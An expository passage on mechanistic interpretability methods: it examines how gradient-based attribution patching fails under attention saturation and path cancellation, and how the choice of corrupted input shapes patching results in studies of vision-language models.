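Gradients can greatly underestimate the effect of a patch when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens according to the difference between their scores. At a difference of 8, the first token gets 99.97% of the attention, and small changes in the difference barely affect its share. A patch changes the difference to −2, which cuts the token's share to 12%. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of 0.3 percentage points, but the actual drop is 88 points.

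AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly after a change to the queries or keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores, and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, this gives the full drop of 88 points. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction would predict a drop of only 2 points, because the curvature at a difference of 8 is also tiny. Its warning ratio would be about 5, however, so it would flag the estimate as unreliable without correcting it.

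The other failure occurs when a component's effects along different paths nearly cancel, because a modest error in one path can then remove almost the whole estimated effect. Suppose patching a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 3 through a later layer, so the real change is 2. If the gradient-based estimate for the second path is −4.9, the total estimate is 0.1, and the component falls far down the ranking.

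To catch such cases, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the later layer in the example gives 5. In a model with ten layers, the average would be about 0.64, more than six times the original estimate. Averaging absolute values discards the sign, so the result is useful for finding candidates but doesn't predict the effect of patching them.

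Integrated gradients address saturation more generally. In the attention example, they predict a drop of 89 percentage points using five evenly spaced points, close to the actual drop of 88. A faster version avoids a separate calculation for every component by moving the whole input in steps from the corrupted example to the original and using each gradient for all components. But all the components then change together, so the result is no longer the effect of replacing just one.

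It isn't clear that AtP* would correct the estimates for π0.5, because Wulff and Cangelosi replaced attention outputs and AtP*'s exact recalculation applies only to queries and keys. It also wouldn't fix saturation in later layers that respond to the new output. Integrated gradients would be a better test of Wulff and Cangelosi's explanation. Kramár and colleagues also suggest patching random groups of components that the estimate ranked low, to see whether any of them are important. That would fill the gap left by checking only selected layers.

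### What the corrupted image removes

Patching compares two runs, so its result depends on both the component and the second input. A component with the same activation in both runs has a patching effect of zero, whatever its gradient.

Suppose a model sees a red strawberry and has to name its colour, and one component contributes to the logit for "red" in three ways. It adds 2 for red and subtracts 2 for blue. It adds 1.5 for recognising a strawberry, because strawberries are usually red, and another 0.5 whenever the input looks like an ordinary image. Restoring this component after three kinds of corruption gives:

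| Corrupted input | Effect from colour | From recognising a strawberry | From an ordinary-looking input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same strawberry in blue | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average visual tokens | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Heavy noise | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Recolouring and noise give the same total, but only recolouring isolates the colour. Average tokens, which Batra and colleagues used to trace their spatial features, fall between the two in how well they isolate it.

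In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five models that sometimes claim to see an absent object. They added random noise to every visual token, at three times the tokens' standard deviation, and this reduced accuracy to about chance. They then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time and measured the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

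Noise this strong makes a typical token vector about three times its usual length, so the network receives input unlike what it saw in training. A gradient taken at the noised input would reflect how the network behaves on noise, and a linear estimate would have to extrapolate a long way from there to a normal image.

Liu and colleagues found that the blocks they link to visual evidence supported the right answer when the model was right, but the wrong answer when it hallucinated. They interpret the reversal as a sign that the model's visual representations have come to follow its language-based expectations. Much of the reversal follows from the method, because restoring a block pulls the output back towards whatever answer the model gave without noise, which was wrong in the hallucinated cases. They also selected these blocks for having higher effects on correct answers than on hallucinated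 ones.

The study also restored whole groups of blocks together. On average, the joint effect was 0.32 times the sum of the separate effects, which the study presents as evidence that the blocks carry overlapping information. But the sum uses the absolute values of the separate effects, so opposing effects can also produce a low ratio. If one block raises the score by 3, another lowers it by 2, and the two don't interact, the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. On correct answers, 17–39% of the effects in the visual-evidence group were negative, so some of the apparent overlap may be cancellation.

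Exact patching was practical at the block level. Each model has two blocks per layer, or 56 to 96 in total, and exact patching on 1,000 questions took 2 to 18 hours per model on one graphics card.

Swapping two objects in the image is a much narrower change. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) paired images in which two objects, such as a square and a circle, trade places, and asked the same question about both. The correct answer changes from "left" to "right", but the objects and the wording stay the same. They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly both times. Restoring a head therefore always moves the output towards a correct answer, which avoids the problem with hallucinated answers.

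In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, about 1% of the attention heads in the language model accounted for most of the effect. The best single head in Gemma3-4B, whose language model has only 272 heads, restored the original answer completely. In InternVL3.5-4B, which has 1,152, the best head restored about a quarter of the difference. No single head in the vision encoders had a noticeable effect, although the encoders must carry the objects' positions because the language model has no other access to the image. Many encoder heads probably carry the same information, so restoring one leaves it in conflict with the others.

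*V-SEAM* limits the change further by outlining the relevant part of the photograph and editing only that part. It keeps a pair only if the model's answer changes. Checkers discarded about 10% of the edits because the edits had failed or had altered something else. Objects, attributes and relations are edited separately to show where in the model each kind of information matters, whereas noise over the whole image would mix the three. In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, information about objects reached the question's tokens in earlier layers than information about attributes and relations.

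Even with the image fixed, the choice of contrast can determine which components patching identifies. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five vision-language models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt asked for the colour in the image, and another asked for the object's usual colour. Swapping activations between the two prompts singled out 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads. Zeroing the heads that promoted the switch to the usual colour changed 68–96% of answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the visible one. They conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a few specialised heads to answer from learned knowledge.

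But both runs used the same blue strawberry, so a head that carries "blue" equally under both prompts has the same activation in each. This comparison can't find such a head, however much the model relies on it. Lietzow and colleagues therefore repeated the search with one prompt and two images, the original and the recoloured one. Zeroing the heads found this way changed 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. They point out that this is still well below 68–96%, but the two ranges come from different sets of heads. Even the larger figure may understate the role of vision, because the search tests one head at a time and could miss some heads if several carry the colour.
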